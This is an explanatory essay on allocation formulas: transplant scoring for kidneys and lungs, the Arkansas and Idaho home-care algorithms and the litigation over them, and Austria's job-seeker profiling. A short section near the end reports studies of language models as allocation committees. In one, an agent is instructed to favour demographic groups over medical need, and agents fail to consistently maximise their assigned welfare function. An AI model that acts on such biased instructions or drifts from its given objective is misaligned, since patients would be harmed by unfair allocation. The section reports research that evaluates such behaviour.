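The committee presented its plan in February 2007 at an airport hotel in Dallas. David Robinson, who wrote the main history of the redesign, *Voices in the Code*, says in a Tech Policy Press interview of the same name that hundreds of people attended, including transplant recipients, living donors, surgeons and data scientists. According to the Sun Journal (2007), they heard that the plan would add 11,457 years of life.

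Michael Abecassis, a transplant surgeon in Chicago, asked how he was supposed to tell a 55-year-old that he was too old for a kidney. He also feared that people would donate fewer organs if they stopped trusting the system. J. Richard Thistlethwaite, another surgeon, disliked the plan's emphasis on length of life over quality. Norma Knowles, who at 38 might well have gained from the plan, asked who could say that an older person's five years mattered less than a younger person's nine. Her objection is close to the one John Harris made to QALYs.

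Mark Stegall, the surgeon who led the study group, said that once he had seen how many years were at stake, he found it hard to argue against trying to gain them.

### Adding credit for time on dialysis

Patients also told the committee that they wanted a way to move up over time. Its 2008 version therefore gave points for years on dialysis (t) and for sensitisation (s), the percentage of donors whose tissue the patient's antibodies would attack:

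score = 0.8 × (1 − d) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × d) × t + 0.04 × s.

Here d is an index of the donated kidney, from 0 for the longest-lasting to 1 for the shortest-lasting. The formula is a weighted sum whose weights depend on d. A year of LYFT counts four times as much as a year on dialysis when d is 0, and doesn't count at all when d is 1.

Suppose a younger patient has a LYFT of 10 and has spent one year on dialysis, while an older patient has a LYFT of 4 and has spent eight years on it. Neither is sensitised, and for simplicity each patient's LYFT is the same for every kidney. The younger patient scores higher for the best kidney, with 8.2 points to 4.8, and the older patient scores higher for the worst, with 8 points to 1. Their ranking reverses at d = 0.33.

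Even for the best kidney, time on dialysis keeps a weight of 0.2. The committee worried that patients with a high LYFT who could get a kidney at once would stop looking for a living donor. That had happened after the network gave children priority for kidneys from young donors.

In simulations, the 2008 version gained 3,402 life-years in its first year, but with a large shift between ages:

| Age of recipient | Share of kidneys under the rules then in force | Share under the 2008 version |
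|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 to 64 | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| 65 and over | 12.2% | 8.5% |

Black patients' share would have risen from 32.5 to 37.7 percent, so a committee that cared about both race and age had no obviously fairer option.

The 3,402 years are also hard to compare with the 11,457 announced in Dallas. In the 2008 simulations, recipients lived 10,268 more years after their transplants, but the net gain was a third of that, presumably because the younger recipients would also have lived longer on dialysis. The Dallas figure may have been the increase in years lived after transplant rather than the net gain.

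### The best fifth of kidneys

The committee's next plan, known as 20/80, would have given the best 20 percent of kidneys to the 20 percent of patients with the longest expected survival. The rest would have gone first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. An editorial in MDedge's *Implications of the New Kidney Allocation Proposal* called this much better than LYFT, though it still moved transplants from older to younger people. The federal government objected that matching by age violated the Age Discrimination Act, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an account of a seminar by Robinson. One patient with an inherited kidney disease had made the related point that living healthily had kept their kidneys working longer, and they would now rank lower because they needed a transplant at an older age.

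The rule in force since 4 December 2014 keeps the first part of 20/80 and drops the age bands. The fifth of patients with the longest expected survival have priority for the best fifth of kidneys (*Impact of Comorbidities on the Long-Term Survival Rate of Patients*). For the other kidneys, waiting time matters most, and since 2014 it has included time on dialysis before a patient joined the list (*Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation*).

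Expected survival depends on age, diabetes, earlier transplants and years on dialysis. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* gives the full formula. For a patient on dialysis who has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, it comes down to

0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1),

where a lower score means longer expected survival and nobody gets a bonus for being under 25. Five years on dialysis raise the score as much as 12 years of age, so a patient can wait so long that he or she drops out of the priority group. Diabetes counts for even more. After a year on dialysis, a 30-year-old with diabetes has about the same score as a 54-year-old without it.

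This score predicts only survival after a transplant, not how the patient would fare on dialysis. In 2008 the committee had rejected a scheme that grouped all patients this way, because it ignored people who would do well with a transplant but badly without one. The compromise brought the idea back for a fifth of the kidneys. It still depends heavily on age, but now as part of a prediction rather than as a rule about who may receive whose kidney.

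For older patients, the rule mainly affects which kidneys they can get. They are largely excluded from the longest-lasting fifth, but can still compete for the rest by waiting. *Impact of Comorbidities* notes that they often receive lower-quality kidneys and have worse results. *Fixing a Mismatch* criticises the system for having no similar priority at the other end of the scale. A 75-year-old might do well with a kidney likely to last five to eight years if it came soon, but gets no special priority for one.

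The total gain in years was probably modest. UNOS (2013), the non-profit that ran the network, gave its board three sets of simulations. The median gain per transplant in these ranged only from 5.50 to 5.81 years.

Robinson sees the ten-year process as a relatively successful case of public participation. According to the summary of his book from its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials gradually built a shared understanding. But he told the Stanford seminar that legal and political authorities limit what the public can decide. He added that published documents were not enough for an outsider to follow the debate, and that a few minutes with a participant had changed his view of it.

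The argument over age also drew attention away from geography. In 2007, patients waited eight to ten years for a kidney in New York City and two years in Albany, a difference that neither LYFT nor 20/80 would have removed.

### Waiting time lost to a race adjustment

The committee had left patients' race out of LYFT because hospitals might not record it consistently, but race already affected the waiting list through a laboratory formula. Patients who are not on dialysis start accruing waiting time once their estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, falls to 20. Laboratories estimate this rate from a blood test, and the older equations raised the result by 16 to 18 percent for Black patients, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*.

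A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have had an adjusted estimate of about 21, too high to qualify. Waiting time would have started only when the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17, rather than 20. If kidney function declined by two points a year, the patient lost a year and a half of waiting time.

OPTN banned the adjustment in June 2022, but *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that the ban did nothing for people already on the list. OPTN's second policy, *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, took effect on 5 January 2023. It gave hospitals a year to go through their lists, find old test results and apply for the waiting time their patients had lost.

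By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received a total of 51,061 years of waiting-time credit, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*, which reports on a study in JAMA Internal Medicine. The median credit was 1.7 years, but the mean was about 2.4 because some patients had lost far more time. The researchers associated the policy with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates.

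HCPLive (2026) adds that the study found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for other patients, though a small loss could have gone undetected. Black candidates were 31 percent of the sample, so if the number of kidneys had been fixed, everyone else would have received roughly 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings.

Many eligible patients got nothing back. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that 32 percent of Black candidates' listings received a change in the first year. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one hospital:

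| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received credit | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

To get the waiting time back, a patient needed blood tests from before dialysis. People who first saw a doctor after their kidneys had failed were the least likely to have these tests, so the remedy probably worked best for those who already had better care.

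### A hundred points for a lung

In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued UNOS because a lung from just across the border in New Jersey would have gone to a patient there, even one who needed it less. The network replaced its fixed territories with circles around each donor's hospital. In March 2023 it abolished the boundaries for lungs and made distance one of several factors in a patient's score.

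OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and those in force since 7 May 2026:

| Source of points | Maximum in 2023 | Maximum since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short expected survival without a transplant (within one year) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Long expected survival with a transplant (within five years) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
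| Antibodies against many donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height that is hard to match | 5 | 4.72 |
| Joined the list before the age of 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has donated an organ | 5 | 4.72 |
| Short distance between the hospitals | 10 | 15 |

OPTN's *Request for Feedback* first invited the public to help choose the weights. The lung specialist Maryam Valapour and her colleagues describe several rounds of "revealed preference" analysis, which infers people's priorities from the choices they make. These rounds suggested 15 percent for the three biological factors and 20 percent for access. The network later raised the weight for access to 25 percent.

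The lung committee also wanted to see the effects of different weights for urgency, survival and distance. Physician's Weekly reports that in the resulting simulations, six versions of the score reduced deaths on the waiting list by 36 to 47 percent. The reduction was larger when distance had less weight and urgency had more. Public preferences were therefore not the only basis for the largest weights.

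A weight sets only the maximum. The points in between depend on a curve, and the curves contain value judgements too. HRSA's *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score*, from the federal agency that oversees the network, gives the formula for urgency as

23.61 × (25^(1 − w/365) − 1) / 24,

where w is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant. A patient who can expect half a year gets only a sixth of the points. For somebody close to death, one day less adds about 0.22 points, 25 times as much as for somebody almost certain to survive the year. A day more of survival after a transplant always adds 0.013.

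### Two patients, one lung

HRSA works through examples with invented patients, including a 69-year-old who once donated an organ and a very short 16-year-old whose antibodies rule out all but about one donor in a million.

| | 16-year-old | 69-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive in the next year without a transplant | 347 | 200 |
| Expected days alive in five years with a transplant | 1,650 | 1,270 |
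| Points for urgency | 0.17 | 3.23 |
| Points for survival | 21.34 | 16.42 |
| Points for biology | 14.11 | 3.42 |
| Points for access | 18.89 | 4.72 |
| Points for distance | 13.14 | 12.89 |
| Total | 67.64 | 40.69 |

The 16-year-old gets the lung, despite being far more likely than the 69-year-old to survive the year without it. Their combined scores for urgency and survival differ by less than two points, and almost all of the difference in their totals comes from biology and access. Even if the 69-year-old were about to die and received every point for urgency, their total would be only 61.1 if nothing else changed.

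That looks harsh, but the teenager may never be offered another compatible lung. A one-year survival forecast doesn't account for future offers, and the biological points partly make up for this. The 19 points for youth need a different justification, because they also go to children who are easy to match.

### Blood type O

The score soon put patients with blood type O at a disadvantage. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, about half of all donors, but patients of any blood type can accept those lungs. The new score dropped the old rules' priority for patients with the same blood type as the donor.

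Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, recalls a significant and unexpected fall in transplants for type O patients, and says the simulations had underestimated the effect of dropping the old priority. The network corrected the points on 27 September 2023. Type O now earns the maximum, whereas on the curve that the score uses for height and antibodies, a patient incompatible with half of all donors earns just 9 percent of the maximum. Sinha writes that the correction improved transplant rates, but by 2025 the lung committee was proposing further help for type O patients.

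OR Manager's *Lung transplant waitlist deaths drop under new composite allocation system* (2025) reports a study of 24,368 patients, which found that deaths and removals from the list fell overall under the composite score. Among the most urgent 5 percent, patients were three times less likely to die waiting than before 2017, according to RT Magazine. Part of that improvement came from abolishing the old territories in 2017 rather than from the score.

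A score also decides only who gets the first offer. MIT (2025) describes a study of more than 160,000 transplant candidates from 2010 to 2020, in which doctors' odds of accepting an offered organ were lower for Black patients than for similar White patients, by 20 percent for lungs and 7 percent for livers. The researchers could not rule out medical reasons missing from the data, but better weights would not remove the gap because it arises after patients are ranked.

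### More points for short journeys

In October 2025 HRSA reported that more lungs had gone to patients out of turn since the score's introduction, as the organisations that place organs skipped names on the list. On 20 November the network's board voted, as an emergency measure, to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 points and reduce the other weights in proportion. It hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals at the top of each list would make the order easier to follow.

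The change in the curve matters more than the change in the weight. Being 1,000 nautical miles from the donor instead of 400 lowered a patient's score by about 1.3 points under the old formulas, and now lowers it by 9. Over that range, 100 extra nautical miles offset 116 days of expected survival after a transplant.

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) protested that the board appeared to have overridden its own lung committee's unanimous advice, and argued that the problem had largely resolved itself. Two doctors who direct a lung programme in Tampa warned that older patients with scarred lungs would lose the offers from distant donors that they depend on. Sinha saw the six months between the vote and the start date as evidence that there was no emergency. He suggested that if distance had to count for 15 points, they should come from children's priority alone.

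The public helped set the original weights but could comment on the new ones only after the vote. HRSA announced that comments were open until 3 July 2026. The change expires in May 2027 unless the board makes it permanent.

Plans for similar scores for other organs are on hold, so kidneys remain under the 2014 rules. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, gave lack of money as the main reason. He wanted a plan to stop out-of-turn lung offers and another for monitoring the next organ to get a score, perhaps the heart, before work resumed. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) attributes the pause to the out-of-turn offers.

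### Language models as the committee

Some researchers have begun to test language models on decisions like these. York University's *Can AI reduce bias in liver transplant waitlists?* describes a study in The Lancet Digital Health in which several models each took a clinical role on a mock liver transplant committee. The models predicted survival with 95 percent accuracy at six months and 92 percent at one year on records of more than 8,000 American recipients. They identified reasons against a transplant in simulated patients with more than 98 percent accuracy.

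The survival figures are less impressive than they sound because most liver recipients survive the first year, so a program that predicted survival for everybody might do nearly as well. Human committees had already approved all the real patients, so the study cannot show whether the models would have been fairer to the people whom committees turned away, which is where its authors suspect bias.

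*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* studies a task closer to allocation. Two agents built on older open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, had three rounds to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing hours among eight invented patients. One agent had documents on an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or maximin. The other had either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain demographic groups over medical need. The guided agent partly restored access for the groups its opponent had disadvantaged, and the agreed division could meet fairness criteria that neither agent's own proposal met. But agents did not consistently maximise the welfare function they were given. A negotiated allocation also has no fixed weights to look up, whereas a patient passed over for a lung under the American score can see how many points they lost because of distance.

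## Calculating hours of care in Arkansas and Idaho

Arkansas and Idaho provide home care to disabled people through Medicaid "waivers", under which people who qualify for a nursing home or another institution can get help with washing, dressing and eating in their own homes. When formulas cut this care, the people who received it had no table of points to consult like the one for lungs.

Home care costs much less than an institution, but states still limit it. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by the lawyers who sued the state, gives official estimates from around 2017 of $18,170 a year for the average person in the home-care programme and $50,100 for someone in an institution. The programme had 8,176 places. For about 17 years, according to the case-summary site Midpage, nurses decided how many hours of help each person needed, and two nurses could easily disagree about the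 same person.

In January 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services merged two older programmes into ARChoices and began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of care people would get. The department said the federal Medicaid agency (CMS) had approved the merger on the understanding that the state would use "an objective tool" to allocate hours. Fairness here meant that people who gave the same answers would get the same hours.

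### Twenty-three groups

The algorithm, known as Resource Utilization Groups or RUGs, worked in three steps:

1. A nurse visited the person and went through more than 280 questions. Many of them scored the help needed with a task, such as eating or turning over in bed, from 0 (independent) to 6 (total dependence). Others covered diagnoses, treatments and problems such as pressure sores.
2. The algorithm used the answers to put the person in one of 23 groups.
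3. The department gave everyone in a group the same number of hours per week.

Nurses had asked the same questions since 2013, but until 2016 they could still set the hours themselves.

Because everyone in a group gets the same number of hours, a small change in one answer can have a large effect. Suppose a much simpler algorithm adds up the scores for four tasks, and gives 40 hours a week to people with at least 15 points and 30 hours to people with 10 to 14. If a nurse scores someone's need for help with eating as 4 ("extensive assistance") instead of 5 ("maximal assistance"), the total could fall from 15 to 14, and the person would lose ten hours a week. Someone whose total fell from 20 to 15 would lose no hours.

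The example also shows that the algorithm did not remove the nurses' judgement. They no longer chose the hours, but they still chose between a 4 and a 5, without knowing how their choice would affect the hours. Legal Aid says the nurses did not know how the algorithm worked.

No one could check whether the hours suited the groups, either. The department had set the hours itself, and it admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it had based them on.

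### Who lost hours

A departmental review in May 2016 found that 47 percent of the people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. The department published no figures on how much they lost or how much others gained. About 100 people went to Legal Aid. Most of them had been getting at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost 20 to 60 percent of those hours. Legal Aid concluded that the most disabled people had probably suffered most. That is plausible, but people with large cuts are also the most likely to look for a lawyer.

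Seven of them sued in state court in January 2017. They said the algorithm had cut their hours by 43 percent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A cut of that size would leave about 32 hours a week for someone who had received 56, the most that physically disabled adults could get under the old rules. The consequences they described included going without food, staying in soiled clothes and a greater risk of falling, according to Midpage's summary of the case. The state's supreme court agreed that money could not repair such harm and upheld a temporary order protecting the seven.

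Cuts like these may not save money. The programme spent an average of $8,504 per person on its own services, so a 43 percent cut would save about $3,700 a year. Institutional care costs nearly $32,000 a year more per person than care at home. If the cuts forced one person in nine into an institution, the savings would be gone.

The department's director for ageing services and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it, whereas a nurse can be asked to explain an unusual number of hours. In a federal trial in 2016, the department's software and the founder of the RUGs system produced different results for the same client. This undermined the main argument for the algorithm, which was that it was consistent.

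### A ruling about notice

On 14 May 2018 Wendell Griffen, a county judge, barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The public notice in 2015 had not explained the nature and importance of the change. The ruling therefore concerned how the state had introduced the algorithm, and did not decide whether the hours of care were enough.

The department tried to get round the problem with an emergency rule. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports that Griffen again ordered it to stop, a week after his first order. Two days later he held it in contempt, as Davis reported in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state's supreme court overturned the contempt finding in 2019.

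In its defence, the department could cite an email, quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, in which CMS said it had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not accept "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". Griffen had forbidden the algorithm and CMS had ruled out nurses' judgement, so the department had no lawful way to give anyone hours. This is a good argument for having some formula but a poor one for this formula, since CMS had not required the department to base hours on data that nobody could find. Chief Justice Dan Kemp, who dissented from the 2019 decision, noted that nothing before the court showed that the department had asked CMS whether it could use another method.

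Legislators let the rules through, but the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that Kim Hammer, one of the chairmen who reviewed them, said RUGs "is not the system we want". By late 2025 the department was revising its rules for a different assessment, with a proposed start in April 2026 (*Personal Care and Arkansas Independent Assessment Provider Manuals*, 2025).

### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget in dollars to plan their care. Many budgets fell in 2011, by up to 42 percent according to the complaint that followed, as quoted by Courthouse News. When people asked why, the state said the reasons were "trade secrets", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represented the roughly 3,600 participants.

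The formula became public through the lawsuit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how it worked. An assessor visited the person, filled in a form of about six pages and entered the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum, the "constant", and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, K.C., the first steps were:

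| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Constant | $24,476.75 |
| Age | −$3,190.68 |
| Living situation | +$8,881.87 |
| Running total | $30,167.94 |

Further answers raised or lowered the total, and the final figure was her budget. The formula is a linear regression, with the constant and the adjustments chosen to best reproduce what Medicaid had paid for earlier participants. Budgets change more gradually under this formula than hours do under Arkansas' groups, though a few points on a behaviour questionnaire could still change a budget by thousands of dollars.

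Most of the past records were unusable. The state began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as clearly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or implausible, including one with a budget of $24 million. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733. The court put the loss at 66 percent, but that seems to leave out the first 1,300 records. With those included, 79 percent of the original records went unused.

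The state replied that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. That was probably enough to estimate averages, but the estimates are reliable only if the missing records resemble the rest. The state's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented because of a change in its record-keeping.

### The constitutional ruling

On 28 March 2016 Judge Lynn Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property, violating their constitutional right to due process. Benefits that a person already receives count as property. His ruling went further than the Arkansas one because it concerned the quality of the formula as well as the procedure around it.

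Winmill relied mostly on the state's own testimony. Its officials estimated that the tool gave too little to 10 to 15 percent of participants, or hundreds of people. They had intended to recalculate it every year but had never done so, and had never checked how many budgets were insufficient. One official said that lawyers had advised against testing or improving the tool during the case. Before the state abolished a form of human review, reviewers had raised 62 percent of the budgets they reconsidered. People with good reason to complain were presumably more likely to ask for a review, so this figure can't be taken as the error rate for all budgets.

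With a formula that will be wrong for hundreds of people, a great deal depends on the appeals. To decide what procedure the constitution requires, American courts weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how much a safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Winmill found several faults:

- Officials could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the law nor the state had defined. They told people that they had lost this first review without saying why.
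- A hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the budget.
- The state did not allow people to use the questionnaire booklet at a hearing, because its publisher held the copyright. Nobody could prove a scoring error without it.
- Many participants could not read the notice about their budget, let alone gather medical reports and question witnesses. In 2015, 859 of them had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them.

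He ordered the state to produce plans within 90 days to improve and regularly test the tool, define "health and safety", make the booklet available and find every participant a suitable representative for an appeal. He wrote that the Court was "not requiring perfection". He did not forbid formulas, and he refused to rule that Idaho must ignore its budget.

### Why an average is not an entitlement

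Consistency has real value. How much care people get should not depend on whether their nurse is generous or their relatives are persuasive, and a formula can prevent that. But it treats people alike only in the respects that the form records. If x stands for a person's answers, a regression of the kind Idaho used estimates

budget(x) = average past spending of people with answers x,

while what one person needs is

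need = budget(x) + e,

where e is everything about the person that the answers miss. Even if e averages out to zero across the programme, everyone with a positive e gets too little.

In practice it may not average out. Past spending shows what the state approved and what people managed to obtain, so it can understate need, as the cost of care did for Black patients in American hospitals. But suppose that it doesn't, and that three people with identical answers need $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000 of care:

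| | Need | Budget | Spent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | $20,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Second person | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Third person | $40,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Average | $30,000 | $30,000 | $26,667 | $3,333 |

The formula has the average exactly right and is perfectly consistent, and the third person goes without a quarter of the care they need.

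The last row also shows what is wrong with Idaho's main defence. The state argued that budgets were adequate because the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics". Because some people need less than their budget and nobody can spend more, average spending is almost bound to fall below the average budget, and would do so even if a third of participants were badly short.

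For the same reason, exceptions may cost less than agencies fear. In the example, the $10,000 that the first person leaves unspent would cover the third person's shortfall, keeping total spending at the $90,000 the state had budgeted. Agencies could then use a formula as a starting point and offer a generous appeals process to the people it fits badly. This works only if people with low needs leave money unspent and the formula is about right on average, which Idaho had not checked.

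Nurses may still have made larger errors than the formulas did. A nurse's decision reflects how lenient the nurse is, but also facts about the person that no form records, and a formula removes both. To find out which matters more, a state could have two nurses assess the same people independently, then check who went without care under each method. Neither state based its defence on such a comparison.

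A similar dispute has arisen over private Medicare plans, which pay for rehabilitation in a nursing home after a hospital stay. The insurer UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing them with earlier patients. The families of two patients who died sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company treated the estimate as a limit and overrode doctors. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and does not decide coverage. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. The judge allowed the claims for breach of contract to proceed because the policies said clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. Idaho's participants could invoke the constitution because a state agency had cut their benefits, but these families have to rely on the wording of an insurance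 policy.

### Ten years without a new tool

Idaho agreed to replace its tool in a settlement that Winmill approved in January 2017, with the aim of finishing within about two years. When the state had not done so by 2020, he set a deadline of June 2022, which the state also missed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* of 31 March 2025 describes what happened.

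A working group that included the participants' lawyers had compared three assessments, and the state chose the Supports Intensity Scale. Nobody in the group seems to have asked at the outset whether participants would be allowed to see the user's manual. In 2021 the lawyers asked for it, but the publisher, an association of disability professionals, refused to make it available to participants. In 2023 another judge, Candy Dale, ruled that Idaho had to disclose the manual to people who requested it for an appeal or find a different assessment, as Lutz (2023) reported in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

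Winmill thought the original choice reasonable, but he held the state in contempt for how it postponed the new assessment. Idaho had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic, and CMS wanted it to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time. The state decided on its own to postpone the new one, without looking for money to run both or asking for a later deadline. Winmill called the contempt finding a close call, ordered the state to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring, and remarked that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise the reform of whole agencies.

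By September 2025 Idaho had shortlisted three assessments and expected to announce its choice by the end of the year, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!*. The state's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026), published with the Idaho Legislature's minutes, says the state had gone "back to square one" and was still working to identify a new model.

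Until it has one, each participant keeps the highest budget they have had since 1 July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This protects people from the old formula but gives up the consistency the formula was supposed to provide. Two people with the same needs can have different budgets because one of them was given a higher budget a decade ago. The arrangement also doesn't protect what the state pays the organisations that provide the care. The January paper sets out an option to remove money that legislators approved in 2022 for services under the settlement. Together with an earlier cut, this would lower payment rates for help at home by 10 percent.

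## Sorting job seekers by their chances in Austria

Austria's public employment service wanted to use a formula to find where its money would have the most effect, whereas Arkansas and Idaho used formulas to estimate how much care a person needs. It commissioned a research company, Synthesis, to predict each unemployed person's chance of finding work. The service planned to spend more on people with middling chances than on those with good or poor ones.

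A test phase began in late 2018, but the data protection authority banned the model in August 2020, a few months before its planned national launch. A court overturned the ban in 2025, long after the service had deleted the system. By then, economists had found little support for the idea that people with middling chances gain most from help.

### Two predictions, three groups

Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, describe the method they developed at Synthesis. It makes two predictions about each person and uses them to form three groups:

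- High: a chance of more than 66 percent of working at least 90 days in the next seven months.
- Low: a chance of less than 25 percent of working at least 180 days in the next two years.
- Middle: everyone else.

Subsidised jobs do not count as work. The service would repeat the predictions as a person's unemployment continued, and caseworkers could change the person's group. People under 25 could not be put in the low-chance group.

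The prediction is essentially the share of similar people who found work in the past. Synthesis also published a regression formula for the short-term chance:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

where s is a sum of points. The reference person is an Austrian man under 30 with only compulsory schooling, who has worked steadily in a service job and lives in a region with a good labour market. He has 0.10 points, which gives him a chance of 52 percent. The table shows what happens if one thing about him changes:

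| Change | Points | Chance of work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 52% |
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.29 | 45% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health limitation | −0.67 | 36% |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 | 59% |

The model counted care duties only for women. The head of the service defended this by saying that such duties had little effect on men's job prospects. The deduction for women caused much of the public anger, although the deductions for age and poor health were almost five times as large.

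Among people with complete records who had just become unemployed, 32 percent were in the high group and 4 percent in the low group. After a year without work, 45 percent were in the low group. At the start of unemployment, the predictions were right for 80 percent of the high group and 85 percent of the low group. Of 440,000 cases a year, about 28,000 involved people who were placed in the high group but did not find enough work.

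### The argument for the middle group

The service reasoned that most people in the high group would find a job anyway, so paying for a course would change little. It thought people in the low group had too little chance of finding a job for an expensive course to help. It therefore expected money to achieve the most in the middle group.

The employment service (AMS) said in material on how to explain the plan to clients that outside organisations would take over intensive support for the low group, freeing its own staff to spend more time on the middle group. The low group would still have had access to 90 to 95 percent of support measures, according to the trade publication PPC Land, but not to expensive specialised training.

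To get the most people into work, the service should spend its money where each euro helps most. If a course added the same number of points to everybody's score, the middle group would come first, because an extra half point would raise a chance of 50 percent by 12 percentage points, but a chance of 10 percent by only 5.5 and one of 90 percent by 4. The reminders to American students about financial aid also worked best for those in the middle.

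But a course may raise some people's chances by more percentage points than others'. Someone with a 15 percent chance may lack a qualification that the course provides, while someone with a 50 percent chance may only be waiting for a vacancy.

The formula cannot show whether help improves people's chances of finding work. It deducts 0.21 points from anyone who took a training course in the previous four years, but caseworkers sending people to courses because they were already struggling is a more likely explanation than the courses keeping them out of work. The formula also uses data on past clients whether or not they received help, so it does not strictly measure need either.

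### Who gained from support

In *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2025) tested the service's argument. They built a close copy of the model and applied it to people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017, before the service used any such groups. They then matched each participant in a support programme with up to four similar people who had not joined one that month. The records included 15 years of work history.

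The table gives the estimated number of extra people in unsubsidised work three years later, for every 100 participants:

| Programme | Middle group | Low group |
|---|---|---|
| Training commissioned by the service | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Temporary jobs in public or non-profit organisations | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Wage subsidies, if every subsidised job is new | 18.3 | 23.9 |
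| Wage subsidies, if employers would have hired anyway | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The true effect of wage subsidies is somewhere between the last two rows. An earlier study estimated that employers would have created about half of the subsidised jobs anyway. The midpoint is about 10 extra people in work in the middle group and 12 in the low group.

Commissioned training is an important exception because it was the largest of the four programmes. If a place costs the same for everyone, moving 100 training places from the low to the middle group would put about two more people in work. Moving 100 temporary jobs the same way would leave about one fewer person in work. The service was therefore partly right about training, but had no good reason to move all its expensive support to the middle group.

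These estimates do not come from a randomised trial, and caseworkers may have chosen the people in the low group who had most to gain. If so, offering places to the rest of that group would achieve less. The study also has no separate estimates for the high group, so it did not test the claim that helping people with good chances is mostly a waste.

Two other studies from the same institute also cast doubt on the plan. *The Suitability of AMS Profiling as an Instrument* concluded that the plan would probably not make support more effective, and *Algorithmic Profiling* found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with poor prospects.

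Eppel and colleagues suggest predicting a programme's effect on job seekers rather than their chance of finding a job. Trials like those used to target cash aid would estimate this effect better than matching does.

### Describing the labour market and acting on it

The service answered accusations of discrimination by saying the model only showed the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This is a reasonable defence of the predictions. If employers are reluctant to hire people over 50, a model that ignores age will overestimate their chances, and somebody who needs help may not get it.

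In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) reply that the description is selective and that using it can make things worse. The service was legally allowed to collect data on how employers recruit, but the model used none. It therefore attributed the effects of discrimination by employers to the characteristics of job seekers. If the service gave people in the low group less support and fewer of them found work, the next version of the model would predict even worse chances for people like them.

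Even with a perfectly accurate description of the labour market, the service would still have to decide how to act on it. Most countries that make such predictions use them to offer early help to people with a poor chance of work, but Austria planned to withhold expensive courses from this group. The deduction of 0.70 points for people over 50 is compatible with either policy, so the service cannot justify its choice by pointing to the labour market.

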